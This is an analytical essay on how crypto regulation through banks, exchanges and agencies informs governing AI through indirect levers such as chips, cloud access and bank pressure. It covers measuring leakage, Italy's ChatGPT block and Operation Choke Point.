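# What crypto regulation reveals about governing AI through indirect levers

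## What indirect levers are and why crypto was governed through them

An indirect lever is a measure that affects an activity through its taxes or something it depends on, such as a bank, supplier or web host, instead of through a law written for the activity itself. Governments tend to use such measures when a technology is new and the legislature has not agreed on rules for it. Cryptocurrency, which began with Bitcoin in 2009, is a well-documented case. The United States has never had a general statute on crypto trading, but since about 2013 its agencies have shaped the industry through banks, exchanges, tax rules and courts. Congress has similarly passed no comprehensive statute on artificial intelligence, but the government can act on the chips, data centres, cloud contracts and payment firms that AI companies depend on. The crypto measures are older, so we can check what became of them.

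The GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025, regulates crypto directly. It requires companies that issue stablecoins, which are crypto tokens meant to keep a fixed value (usually one dollar), to hold a dollar of safe reserves for every dollar of tokens. In March 2013, when no such statute existed, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau for anti-money-laundering rules, used an indirect lever. It published guidance that classified businesses that swap virtual currency for ordinary money as money transmitters, the legal category that already covered firms like Western Union. These businesses had to register, keep records and report suspicious transactions. The guidance put no duty on people who merely used bitcoin to buy things, but it affected anyone who bought coins through a US company, because that company now had obligations to the Treasury.

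Lawyers distinguished direct from indirect regulation before crypto existed, in work on hedge funds. Nabilou applies the distinction to crypto in *How to Regulate Bitcoin?*. Direct regulation of a cryptocurrency would mean rules for its code, its developers, the people who run its computers, and its users. Indirect regulation works through an intermediary, a firm that the activity runs through and that a government can reach. He argues that it works best where there are suitable "surrogate regulators", firms able to monitor and refuse customers on the state's behalf. The two categories overlap in places, and wallet providers appear on both of his lists. He also counts any regulation of exchanges as indirect, even under a statute written for that purpose. When a legislature has stalled, the useful definition is narrower and excludes such a statute. Under that definition, officials pull an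 indirect lever when they use a power they already hold over something else.

### Coins, miners and exchanges

A coin is an entry in a shared ledger, the blockchain. Thousands of computers around the world keep identical copies of the ledger, and no bank holds a master copy. The owner controls a coin with a private key, a long secret number. Whoever has the key can sign a transfer, and the other computers will accept the signature without a name.

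A cryptocurrency needs a way to decide which transfers enter its ledger and in what order. In Bitcoin, computers compete to solve a puzzle that can only be solved by repeated guessing, and roughly every ten minutes a winner adds the next batch of transfers and receives new coins. This is called mining, and the hash rate is the number of guesses the whole network makes per second. Mining takes specialised machines and a great deal of electricity, so it happens in buildings with power contracts, which are much easier to find than coins. Some other cryptocurrencies don't use mining. Ethereum, the second largest, replaced it in 2022 with a system in which participants deposit coins and lose them if they cheat.

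Most owners never deal with any of this. They open an account at an exchange, a company where people trade crypto-assets, usually against ordinary money. The exchange holds the keys, and the customer has a claim on the exchange, which can turn out to be worthless. *Digital Asset Regulation* (Werbach, 2023) mentions QuadrigaCX, a Canadian exchange that made off with hundreds of millions of dollars of its users' funds.

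The alternative is to hold coins without a company. A person withdraws them to a wallet, which is software or a small device that stores the key, and can then pay anyone else with a wallet directly. They can also trade through smart contracts, which are programs that run by themselves on a blockchain once someone has put them there. No firm holds an account that a regulator could order it to freeze.

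Rent and wages, though, are still mostly paid in ordinary money. Most holders eventually want to exchange money for coins or coins for money, and they generally do so through a company: an exchange, the bank where the exchange keeps its deposits, a card network, or a processor that lets a shop accept coins. Nabilou argues that most of the harm crypto does to outsiders also arises at these points of conversion, because fraud, tax evasion and money laundering matter to the rest of society when the proceeds reach the real economy. Stablecoins partly change this, since a trader can sell bitcoin for a dollar token without using a bank. But the token's issuer still needs somewhere to keep its dollars, so the point of conversion has moved to the issuer and become narrower.

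Figures on cross-border crypto trading can also be poor. Werbach reports that daily volume passed $100 billion in late 2021, but he also cites a 2019 analysis of lightly regulated exchanges outside the United States, which found that about 95 percent of their volume was fake, created by traders dealing with themselves. A jump in offshore volume after an American measure may therefore not reflect real migration.

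### Why regulators pressed the middlemen

Governments may have regulated crypto through indirect levers because this was good design or because it was necessary. These two explanations have different implications for AI.

Nabilou argues for indirect regulation as a deliberate choice. Traditional commands need someone to receive them, and Bitcoin's open-source code has no head office. When governments tried outright bans, the industry moved to friendlier countries or the trade went underground. But the technology that was supposed to remove middlemen had produced new ones. Exchanges and custodians appeared because customers found them convenient, and Nabilou expected large miners to become gatekeepers in time too. He concludes that regulators should leave the protocol alone and work through these firms and the banks and payment companies that serve them, provided the arrangement suits the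 middlemen's incentives. A bank that faces a large penalty for one bad customer and earns little from a hundred good ones has good reason to turn them all away. Nabilou was proposing a strategy about ten years after Bitcoin's launch, and he argues that it should work but does not measure whether it did.

Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, grants that blockchains are awkward to regulate. The same token can serve as money, an investment or a membership card, so rules that sort products by type don't work. It can be hard to identify a responsible party, the networks operate across borders, and their users go by pseudonyms. He still thinks blockchains can be regulated, because most of them, including those marketed as decentralised, have significant points of central control.

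Werbach compares crypto to the early internet. In 2000 President Clinton likened Chinese censorship of the internet to nailing Jello to the wall, but China then built the Great Firewall and showed that it could be done. China filters traffic at its borders and imposes its policies on every large service inside them, and few democracies would go that far to control token trading. File sharing, Werbach's other precedent, is a closer parallel. Napster, the first popular service for swapping music files, kept a central index, and US courts were able to shut it down in 2001. Its successors dropped the index, so the music industry needed a new legal theory to sue the companies behind them. The Supreme Court supplied one in 2005 by holding companies liable if they encouraged users to infringe.

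Werbach does not conclude that indirect pressure is enough, because he thinks the internet years showed that Congress, the executive and the courts all had to act before anyone could tell legitimate businesses from the rest. By that standard, the American treatment of crypto looks more like agencies making do than like Nabilou's strategy. Because waiting for Congress would have left crypto unregulated, FinCEN applied its money-transmitter rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices share markets, sued crypto firms one at a time under statutes from the 1930s.

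### From chip to paying customer

AI developers depend on a chain of suppliers, and a government can put pressure on each one. The American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips used for AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Operators install these chips by the thousand in data centres, which need land, cooling and a large supply of electricity. Many AI developers own few chips or none, and rent computing time from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Customers use the chips over a network, so they may be in a different country from the machines. This arrangement, called remote access, lets a company use a chip that it could not legally import.

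A developer with enough compute, meaning processing power, trains a model. The machines process vast amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numerical parameters, and the result is a file of those parameters. The developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, so that every user is a customer who pays by card or invoice and can be cut off. Or it can publish the file as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Publication cannot be undone, and the last two links of the chain no longer apply to anyone who has a copy.

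Paech, in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, observes that everyone else depends on a handful of firms for hardware, cloud capacity and underlying models. He worries about financial stability, because trouble at one of these firms would spread to the banks that all rely on it. But the same concentration gives governments leverage. The United States already uses it, most recently through a November 2026 rule that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies (described by the law firm Morrison Foerster in "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...", November 2026). Other levers include procurement (refusing to buy from a developer that fails certain conditions), insurance, and permits for land, water and power.

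Nabilou's main reason for regulating Bitcoin through middlemen is that no central organization runs it. That reason barely applies to AI, because the leading developers are companies that a statute could regulate directly. Open-weight models are the exception, because the developer no longer controls how a model is used once its weights are public. For the rest of the industry, the parallel with crypto is that agencies are using indirect levers out of necessity, because Congress has not passed a direct law.

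### The stall in Congress

Congress has stalled on crypto for most of the industry's life. Bitcoin appeared in January 2009 and FinCEN issued its guidance in 2013, but neither chamber passed a bill on crypto markets as a whole until May 2024, when the House did. The Senate never voted on that bill. The first major federal crypto statute, the GENIUS Act, followed in July 2025 and covers only stablecoins.

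In the same month, the House passed the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (CLARITY Act) to cover the rest of the market. The bill was more than 600 pages long when it reached a Senate vote. According to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026), it would have divided oversight between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a much smaller agency that would have received the larger share. Opponents thought the industry was choosing a weaker supervisor for itself, which crypto executives denied. Before the vote, an executive at Coinbase, a large American exchange, complained that tens of millions of people hold products without clear oversight. Both camps said they wanted regulation but disagreed over how strict it should be.

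A motion to advance the Clarity Act failed in the Senate on 15 September 2026, with 49 votes in favor and 50 against. It needed 60 votes to pass. All Democrats and four Republicans opposed it (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026).

Accounts of why the bill failed differ. Patrick Witt, who negotiated for the White House as head of its crypto council, says the two sides had settled most matters of substance and blames election politics and a crowded Senate calendar. NPR describes entrenched Democratic opposition to the bill's content. Every Democrat voted against it seven weeks before a midterm election, which is consistent with both accounts. Witt puts the chance of reviving parts of the bill at "under fifty percent, but it's not zero", according to Basis Desk's *Patrick Witt* (2026), which summarizes a report by the crypto news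 site Cointelegraph. That may be optimistic. The bill lapses with the current Congress on 3 January 2027, as Daodu (2026) notes in *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*, and the Democrats who voted against it won both chambers in November. The legal news service Law360, in *Fintechs Prepare For Blue Wave's Flood Of Investigations* (2026), expects the crypto industry to face inquiries into consumer protection, financial crime and its ties to the Trump administration. As of December 2026, the United States has a stablecoin law but no crypto market law, nearly eighteen years after Bitcoin began.

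There is less federal law on AI. Congress has passed no general statute, only laws on particular harms, such as the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, so states have kept writing their own rules, and the White House has since moved towards overriding them. Paech describes firms as caught between shifting regimes in Brussels, Washington and the states. The European Union did pass a direct law, the AI Act, but in May 2026 its lawmakers struck a deal to delay the strictest rules for high-risk systems, in some cases to 2028.

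Washington has voluntary commitments from AI companies instead of a statute. The companies made them in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general, because the administration has told federal agencies to use the term for all of it (Arnold & Porter, November 2026, "What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'..."). Reuters (December 2026), in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", reported that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later.

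A voluntary promise has no penalty of its own, but it can expose a company to legal action. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to think carefully before making such commitments and to check them against what they are telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. If a company tells the White House one thing and a state prosecutor another, the prosecutor could use the inconsistency to build a case against it.

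The new Congress may do more. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill in September 2026, amid worry that developers were losing control of their most capable models. Smith (2026) thinks in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that a federal standard is possible after the Democratic victory, but does not expect the patchwork of state rules to disappear. Any such bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate, the threshold that stopped the CLARITY Act, and President Trump can veto it until January 2029.

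Congress can investigate without the president's signature. Democrats gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of what Democrats say they will do with it. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, has promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls on chips. Congress may therefore change how officials use an indirect lever before it passes any AI law.

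### Four questions to ask of a lever

How well a lever works depends on the activity and on the firm in the middle. Four questions bring out most of what matters.

1. Does the activity need the intermediary? A newcomer who wants to turn wages into bitcoin more or less needs an exchange. Someone who already has coins in a private wallet and wants to send them to a friend does not. In AI, a start-up without chips needs a cloud provider, while a hobbyist with an open-weight model and a good computer can do without one. The answer often differs between parts of the same activity, and a lever may then keep beginners out while leaving established users alone.

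2. Are the intermediaries few and within reach? These are separate conditions. A regulator can supervise a few dozen banks and cannot supervise every computer that keeps a copy of the blockchain. But a small number of firms is little use if they all sit abroad, and Paech warns that many critical AI suppliers lie beyond any financial regulator's authority. His suggested remedy is to make access to the national market conditional, so that a foreign firm with customers in the country has something to lose there.

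3. What does substitution or moving cost? Substitution means replacing a blocked intermediary or input with another one. A trader can open an account at a foreign exchange in an afternoon if the exchange will have him. A company that has built a data centre and signed a long power contract cannot move it at all, though it can build the next one somewhere else. Costs also include delay, worse quality and the risk of prosecution, and a determined user may pay them where an ordinary one gives up.

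4. Does the legal power last? An agency's approach can flip with an election. The SEC was aggressive towards crypto under President Biden, and under President Trump it has been led by Paul Atkins, a former adviser to the industry; NPR presents this dependence on who holds the White House as the very thing the CLARITY Act was meant to end. Courts can also take a power away. Yet an indirect lever need not be fragile. FinCEN's 2013 guidance survived the changes of president in 2017 and 2021, probably because it rested on a money-laundering statute from 1970 that both parties wanted to keep.

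## How to tell whether a lever stopped an activity or moved it

When an indirect lever works, officials first see a fall in activity at home, such as fewer trades on domestic exchanges or fewer mining machines drawing power. Some of that activity may have moved elsewhere because of the measure, and the share that did is called leakage. It is estimated by dividing the increase elsewhere by the fall at home, and most of the difficulty lies in finding reliable figures for those two changes.

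### Working out the leakage

1. Take a baseline: the level of the activity at home before anyone expected the measure.
2. Choose a comparison group, meaning similar places that the measure does not touch. The change there shows roughly what would have happened at home anyway.
3. Work out the fall at home, D. This is the level that the comparison group leads us to expect, minus the actual level.
4. Work out the rise elsewhere that the measure caused, M, in the same way: the actual level minus the expected one. "Elsewhere" covers hidden channels inside the country as well as other countries.
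5. Leakage is M / D. The net reduction is D − M.

Suppose a government tells its banks to stop serving crypto exchanges, and some months later trading on domestic exchanges has fallen from $100 million a day to $50 million. Over the same months, trading grew by 10 percent in similar countries that changed no rules and whose exchanges take no customers from the regulated country. Domestic trading should therefore have reached $110 million, so the shortfall, D, is $60 million. Trading on the foreign exchanges that do accept those customers rose from $400 million to $485 million. It would have grown to $440 million anyway, so the excess, M, is $45 million. Leakage is 45/60, or 75 percent, and the net reduction is $15 million a day.

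An analyst who skipped the comparison group would see a fall of $50 million at home and a rise of $85 million abroad, which gives an absurd leakage of 170 percent. Choosing the wrong group would also distort the result. If the analyst compared domestic exchanges with the foreign ones that took in the departing customers, which grew by about 21 percent, the expected level at home would be $121 million and D would be $71 million. The trade that moved would be counted twice, once in the fall at home and again in the growth expected there.

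The ratio is also useful only if D is clearly different from zero. If the fall at home is $2 million with a margin of error of $10 million, M / D can take almost any value, so the analyst should report the two amounts without the ratio.

### Three aims, three verdicts

A government may want to end an activity, remove it from its territory, or bring it under supervision. The figures above support a different conclusion about each goal.

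If the aim was to end crypto trading, the order mostly failed. People still trade $95 million a day, about 14 percent less than the $110 million they would have traded without it.

If the aim was to get the trading out of the country, the order did much better, because domestic volume is 55 percent below its expected level. The $45 million that went abroad doesn't count against the order, but any trade that moved into hidden channels at home would.

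The order made things worse for a government that wanted to supervise the trade. Domestic exchanges used to handle all of it, and the authorities could require them to identify customers and report suspicious transfers. Now those exchanges handle $50 million out of $95 million, so officials can see about half of their residents' trading. FinCEN's 2013 guidance aimed at supervision and let exchanges stay open.

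Governments don't always make their aim clear, so people judge the same measure against different aims and disagree about whether it worked. China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining, for example, looks better as a way to cut China's electricity use than as a way to cut the world's. Similarly, relocating an AI data centre removes its load from the local grid but does very little to address concerns about the model it will train.

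### Where the numbers mislead

The first difficulty is choosing the date from which to measure a rule's effect. A government may announce a rule in March and enforce it in October. An analyst who measures from October will understate D, because some customers will have left before the baseline. Measuring from March includes months before the rule applied to anyone, and some announced rules never take effect. *Bitcoin Market Segmentation and Regulatory Effect* (Dufouleur, 2026), a working paper from the French central bank, gives an example from the United Arab Emirates, where one emirate set up a free zone for crypto firms. The local price of bitcoin matched the dollar price until 13 March 2023, when the authorities announced the zone, and then dropped below it. A larger and more lasting gap opened on 19 October, when the zone took effect. The local currency has a fixed rate against the dollar,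 so exchange rates can't explain the gap. A study that used only one of the dates would have missed part of the change.

Global price swings can be mistaken for the effect of a rule because exchanges usually report volume in dollars. If bitcoin's price halves in the month after a rule, dollar volume drops everywhere, even if people trade as many coins as before. A comparison group removes most of this distortion. It works less well when the regulating country is large, since news from China or the United States can move prices worldwide and leave no group unaffected.

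Some activity goes where nobody counts it. Traders can deal with each other directly, users of a blocked website can route their connection through another country, and some Chinese bitcoin miners kept working covertly after the 2021 ban. Missing this activity makes M too small, so the measure looks more effective than it was.

The affected industry often supplies the data and has an interest in the answer. An exchange fighting a tax, as India's exchanges have done since 2022, benefits from a high leakage figure, which suggests that the tax only drives customers abroad. The agency behind a measure has the opposite interest and will tend to quote D alone. Fake trading can also distort the figures, because if some of the volume that disappeared at home was fake, the real D is smaller than it looks and the real leakage is higher.

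### Three studies of crypto rules

Researchers have looked for these effects across many countries at once, with results that seem to conflict.

Feinstein and Werbach (2021), in *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets*, tested the common warning that regulation drives traders abroad. They gathered regulatory actions (89, according to Dufouleur) from six large jurisdictions, including the United States, China and the European Union. The actions included new licensing regimes, money-laundering enforcement, court decisions, and limits on dealings between crypto firms and the rest of finance. For each one, they checked whether trading in Bitcoin and Ethereum departed from its normal level, both on exchanges in that jurisdiction and worldwide. Across hundreds of versions of their model, they found almost no effect and no consistent movement of traders into or out of the regulated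 jurisdictions.

The study concludes that capital flight should not be a first-order concern for regulators, and that because moving between exchanges is cheap, firms with heavier investments should be even less likely to leave than traders, if traders stay. That goes further than the data allow. The summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Dog that Didn't Bark*, includes estimates for 23 major American actions, and the margins of error extend past zero in both directions, in most cases far past it. Estimates that noisy could hide a substantial fall or rise in trading after some of the actions. The study is good evidence against a large and regular exodus, but only weak evidence that any particular rule did nothing.

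*Regulating cryptocurrencies* (2018), by Auer and Claessens, had found strong price reactions a few years earlier. It was published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. They collected 151 news events about crypto regulation that Reuters reported between January 2015 and June 2018, marked each as good or bad for crypto, and tracked the price of bitcoin around it. Bad news was associated with a price about 0.3 percent lower over two hours and 3.1 percent lower over a day. Some single events had much larger effects. When the SEC refused in March 2017 to allow a bitcoin fund on a stock exchange, the price dropped 16 percent within minutes. Overall, the price fell most on news of outright bans and of treatment as securities. General warnings to the public had no measurable effect.

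Like Nabilou, Auer and Claessens think national rules can work where people convert between money and crypto. They add that opening an account abroad is hard. But they have little evidence on banks. Only four of the 42 events about links between crypto and regulated markets concerned banks, and another four concerned tax. The rest were decisions on token sales and on listing funds or derivatives.

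Dufouleur measures a local price gap rather than volume or the world price. The gap is the percentage difference between bitcoin's price in a local currency, converted into dollars, and its price in dollars. If people could move money and coins freely, traders would buy bitcoin where it was cheap and sell it where it was expensive until the gap closed, so a lasting gap means that something obstructs them. Dufouleur listed 140 rules in 28 countries by the date each took effect and matched them with daily prices in 22 currencies from September 2013.

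Overall, more rules were associated with smaller gaps, especially payment rules, securities laws and schemes that let firms test products under lighter regulation. Each partial ban, however, was associated with a gap about 0.9 percentage points wider, against an average of 6.5 percent. These bans mostly stop banks and other financial firms from dealing in crypto. In a second model that separated lasting effects from immediate ones, the lasting effect of a ban was about 2 points, with no widening detected in the short run. That is plausible for a bank ban, since customers may still have money on an exchange when it starts and only later find that they can't add more.

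This result is the most relevant of the three to indirect levers, but it is fragile. The database contains only 13 bans, and their effect disappeared when Dufouleur modeled them without the other kinds of rule. The price data don't include China or India, although both cut banks off from crypto. Causation could also run the other way, because a government may order banks out of crypto when money is already leaving the country and distorting the local price.

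Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. A world price reflects what traders everywhere expect, including the fear that other governments will copy a ban, so it can fall within the hour even if nobody in the country that acted has sold anything. Local volume is closer to D but very noisy. A price gap shows how hard it has become to move money in and out, and it can take years to settle. A bank ban could therefore lower the world price by 3 percent, leave no clear trace in local volumes over the following weeks, and still leave the local market cut off three years later.

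Two studies still conflict on whether activity falls after regulatory events. Auer and Claessens compared the 30 days before each event with the 30 days after, and found that bad news also reduced the number of transactions and active addresses on the blockchain. Feinstein and Werbach saw no change in worldwide trading volume. This may be partly because exchanges record trades between their own customers on a private ledger, so blockchain counts and exchange volumes cover different activity. A 2020 study by Park and colleagues, cited by Dufouleur, doesn't settle the question. It covered 16 regulatory events in major markets and found that volumes fell and prices rose.

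None of the three studies includes a leakage rate. The closest is a study of China in 2017. Dufouleur reports that Borri and Shakhnov found a large drop in Chinese trading after the government closed domestic crypto exchanges that year. Volumes and relative prices rose in markets that traded bitcoin for Korean won, Japanese yen and US dollars, and on Chinese sites where individuals trade with each other. So the domestic drop (D) was large and the amount that moved (M) was clearly above zero, with one part abroad and another hidden at home. Auer and Claessens saw a similar shift into other Asian currencies in January 2017, when China had only hinted at strict rules, and they warned that regulators would need to coordinate to avoid "leakages".

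### Italy's month without ChatGPT

The best early evidence on an AI service comes from Italy. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. Italy had no AI statute then, and the authority used its existing power over personal data, which makes the block an indirect lever. OpenAI shut out users in Italy, responded to the authority's concerns, and reopened on 28 April.

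*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), released before Italy's block on ChatGPT ended, compared Italian programmers with Austrian and French ones, using a sample of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a code-sharing site. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a finished version of a program on a given day fell by about half over the first two working days, then recovered by the third. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that people had lost time finding a way around the block. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point index on the first working day. Use of the harder-to-detect entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9 percent over the week.

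The estimate that output fell by half was based on how often users published a finished version, which only about one in 40 does on a given day. The other measures of output in that paper showed no significant change. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same authors, replaced that paper. It covers more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison group. In this version, the ChatGPT block had no significant effect on output overall, though users closed fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, perhaps because they stopped spending time on ChatGPT's faulty code. That effect shrank within days.

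*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) used a longer window and got a different answer. It tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before Italy's four-week ChatGPT block, during the block, and for four weeks after it. Before the block, Italian activity moved in step with activity in the other two countries, which supports using them as a comparison group. During the block, Italian output fell by 6.4 percent. Output from novices, the quarter of users with the newest accounts, fell by 15.2 percent and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. The more experienced groups showed no significant change.

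The two teams therefore disagree on whether beginners gained or lost. Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at four working days on either side of the block, just before Easter, and recorded whether each user had done anything on a given day. Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each user did each week, which is probably the better guide to a month-long block. But their weekly estimates are uneven, with clear falls in the first and fourth weeks and little change in between.

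Hidden use affects both results. If some Italians kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, the measured fall in output understates the effect of losing the tool. To address this, Bonabi and colleagues reran their analysis on the first week alone, when they thought few people would have set up a VPN, and got similar figures. But Kreitmeir and Raschky found that searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day, so some people were probably already using them that week.

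All of this concerns output, which is only an indirect measure of use of the service. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues came closer to measuring use by running AI-text detection on the work of financial analysts. AI use by analysts in Italy fell during the block, and they issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. So at least some professionals stopped using AI rather than getting around the block. One reason may be that many employers forbid VPNs on work machines.

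Nobody has estimated the leakage rate for the episode, but it may not matter much for the authority's purposes. The authority had a supervisory aim, which was to make OpenAI comply with privacy law. It got changes within a month because OpenAI wanted its Italian users back, and a few people using VPNs did not weaken that pressure.

Restrictions that last for years give people more time to find substitutes. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, and early users needed a phone number and an internet address from a permitted country. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for hidden use in scientific preprints, papers posted before peer review. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of older abstracts and trained a program to tell the polished versions from the originals, partly by words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve".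 By August 2023 the program flagged about one preprint in eight, and the rate was higher in countries without legal access. More than 80 percent of the preprints from those countries came from China, and the gap appeared before any major Chinese chatbot was open to the public there.

The study calls the restriction ineffective in science. Its data show that the restriction came nowhere near stopping use, but they can't show how far it reduced use, because the restriction began with the product and there is no earlier baseline. Scientists who write in a second language have more reason to want the tool, so use might have been even higher without the restriction. The study tested this by comparing Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was again higher in the restricted ones. That helps, but so many of the papers came from China that it comes close to comparing one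 country with its neighbours.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a market that has grown up around these limits, in which unofficial resellers sell access to leading AI models. Their customers include researchers in restricted countries and people put off by the official prices. OpenAI and its competitors forbid resale, and some resellers deceive buyers about which model they are getting. This deception makes leakage harder to calculate. If a researcher loses access to the real model and buys a weaker one sold under its name, the purchase counts in M as a full replacement, even though the restriction has left the researcher with a worse model.

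## Pressing banks to drop an industry

Most companies cannot pay staff or collect from customers without a bank account, so officials who want an industry to shrink can press its banks to drop it. American bank supervisors can do this without writing a rule. The best-documented attempt is Operation Choke Point, which the US Department of Justice ran from 2013 to 2017 with help from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures bank deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. Its official purpose was to fight fraud by making it hard for high-risk merchants to use the financial system.

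*Defunding Controversial Industries* (Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues, 2023) traces the operation to an article that the FDIC published for bankers in the summer of 2011. The article listed types of merchant that could damage a bank's reputation, including both scams, such as Ponzi schemes, and legal trades, such as firearms, tobacco, dating services and pornography. Payday lenders, which make small, short-term loans at annual rates of several hundred percent, became one of the main targets. In November 2012 a Justice Department attorney wrote in an internal memo that banks were sensitive to the risk of lawsuits and regulatory action, and proposed using that sensitivity. Between February and August 2013 the department sent 60 subpoenas to banks and payment processors, the companies that collect customers' payments for merchants. Congress had passed no law against serving the trades on the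 list.

### From an examiner's question to a closed account

The pressure builds in steps, and a bank can give way at any of them.

1. Officials describe a type of customer as risky. The FDIC did so in its 2011 article and then in a formal letter to banks.
2. Examiners, the agency staff who inspect banks, ask about those customers. The bank has to pull files, justify keeping the accounts and show how it watches them for fraud. For a small account, this can easily cost more than the bank earns from it.
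3. An examiner criticises the bank, in the written report or in conversation. Criticism can lower the bank's confidential rating, and a poor rating raises the price of deposit insurance and makes it harder to win approval for a merger.
4. If the bank holds out, the agency can have its directors sign a memorandum of understanding or a consent order, which is a binding settlement. During Choke Point, some of these documents contained lists of "prohibited businesses", and some banks undertook not to process payments for gun dealers.
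5. Prosecutors can send a subpoena for the bank's records, which suggests that a lawsuit may follow.

Customers rarely learn why a bank closed their account. Federal law does not require the bank to explain, and it forbids the bank to reveal that it has reported a customer for suspicious activity. Examination findings are also confidential.

Examiners could reach legal businesses this way because of a category called reputation risk, the chance that bad publicity will hurt a bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, made it one of nine official risk categories in 1995. Examiners can check a worry about bad loans against borrowers' repayments, but they have no comparable test for whether the public will turn against a bank for serving a tobacco shop. As a result, an examiner's distaste can pass for a judgment about risk.

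How far officials meant to punish legal industries is still disputed. The FDIC's inspector general reported in 2015 no evidence that the agency had used its list to target banks, but bankers had come to believe that the FDIC wanted them to avoid the merchants on it. Investigators for House Republicans found that a senior FDIC official had insisted on mentioning pornography whenever the agency wrote to Congress about payday lenders, to make the lenders look unsavoury. After lawsuits and hearings, the Justice Department ended the operation in 2017.

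### Two studies, two results

Sachdeva and colleagues used confidential Federal Reserve records from 2012 to 2016 to study what happened to the companies on the list. The records cover business loans above $1 million at banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The Justice Department had pressed some of these banks and not others, on different dates, and the economists found no sign that it chose them for their size, health or lending to the listed industries. They could therefore compare targeted and untargeted banks lending to similar firms in the same trade and state. The sample contained 5,670 affected firms.

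The targeted banks did what officials wanted. They cut credit by 9.5 percent to firms with less than $250 million in assets, and the rate at which they ended relationships with affected firms almost doubled, from a base of 4.8 percent a quarter. Larger firms kept their credit lines.

The affected firms then opened relationships with untargeted banks 74 percent more often than before and were less likely to end existing ones. Their total credit did not measurably change, and neither did their profits, investment or defaults, so leakage was close to 100 percent for most of them. But loan terms, which averaged nearly four years, shortened by about two and a half months, and smaller firms had to pledge collateral more often. Small firms with heavy debts lost a modest amount of credit that they could not replace. Large profitable firms ended up with more credit than before, possibly because they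 wanted to protect themselves against being dropped later.

Billy Xu, one of the economists, says the operation fell short because it covered only some banks. In the University of Rochester's *When Washington tried to starve industries of loans*, he compares the operation to turning off one tap in a row of running ones.

None of this covers payday lenders, because few of them borrowed from the largest banks and the economists left out financial firms, as is usual in such work. Baugh (2015), in *Payday borrowing and household outcomes*, studied those lenders and found a much larger effect. He identified 39 online payday lenders in the bank and card records of people who used a budgeting app. By the end of 2014, 26 of the 39 had stopped lending, most within two months of August 2013. Online lenders send out loans and collect repayments through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network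 that US banks use for direct deposits and automatic withdrawals. Lenders can only use it through a bank, so those without one could neither lend nor collect.

Customers of the online payday lenders that closed borrowed less afterwards instead of simply switching to another site. In a sample of 13,353 households, their borrowing from online payday lenders fell from about $250 a month to about $50. Households whose lenders all survived also borrowed less, down from $180 to $100, so Baugh attributes only about $109 a month of the drop to the closures. In states that ban payday lending, where substitutes were hardest to find, borrowing by customers of the closed lenders fell to about $10. These households went on to bounce 17 percent fewer cheques and spend 3 percent more on consumption, which suggests that they hadn't replaced the loans with something equally expensive.

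Baugh's data miss loans from payday shops, which lend cash and take cheques, so a borrower who went to a shop after the website closed would seem to have stopped borrowing. That could explain some of the fall where such shops are legal, but it can't explain much of the fall to $10 in states that ban them. The cause of the closures is also less certain than their timing suggests. In August 2013 New York's financial regulator told 35 online lenders to stop lending in the state and asked 117 banks to help keep them off the ACH network. Some of the closures may have been due more to the state's action than to federal action.

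### Is a loan easier to replace than a payment account?

The two results may differ because credit is easier to replace than payment access. A gun dealer that loses a credit line needs only one other bank willing to lend. A payday lender needs a bank to process thousands of small withdrawals every week, and that bank has to answer for any that customers say they never agreed to.

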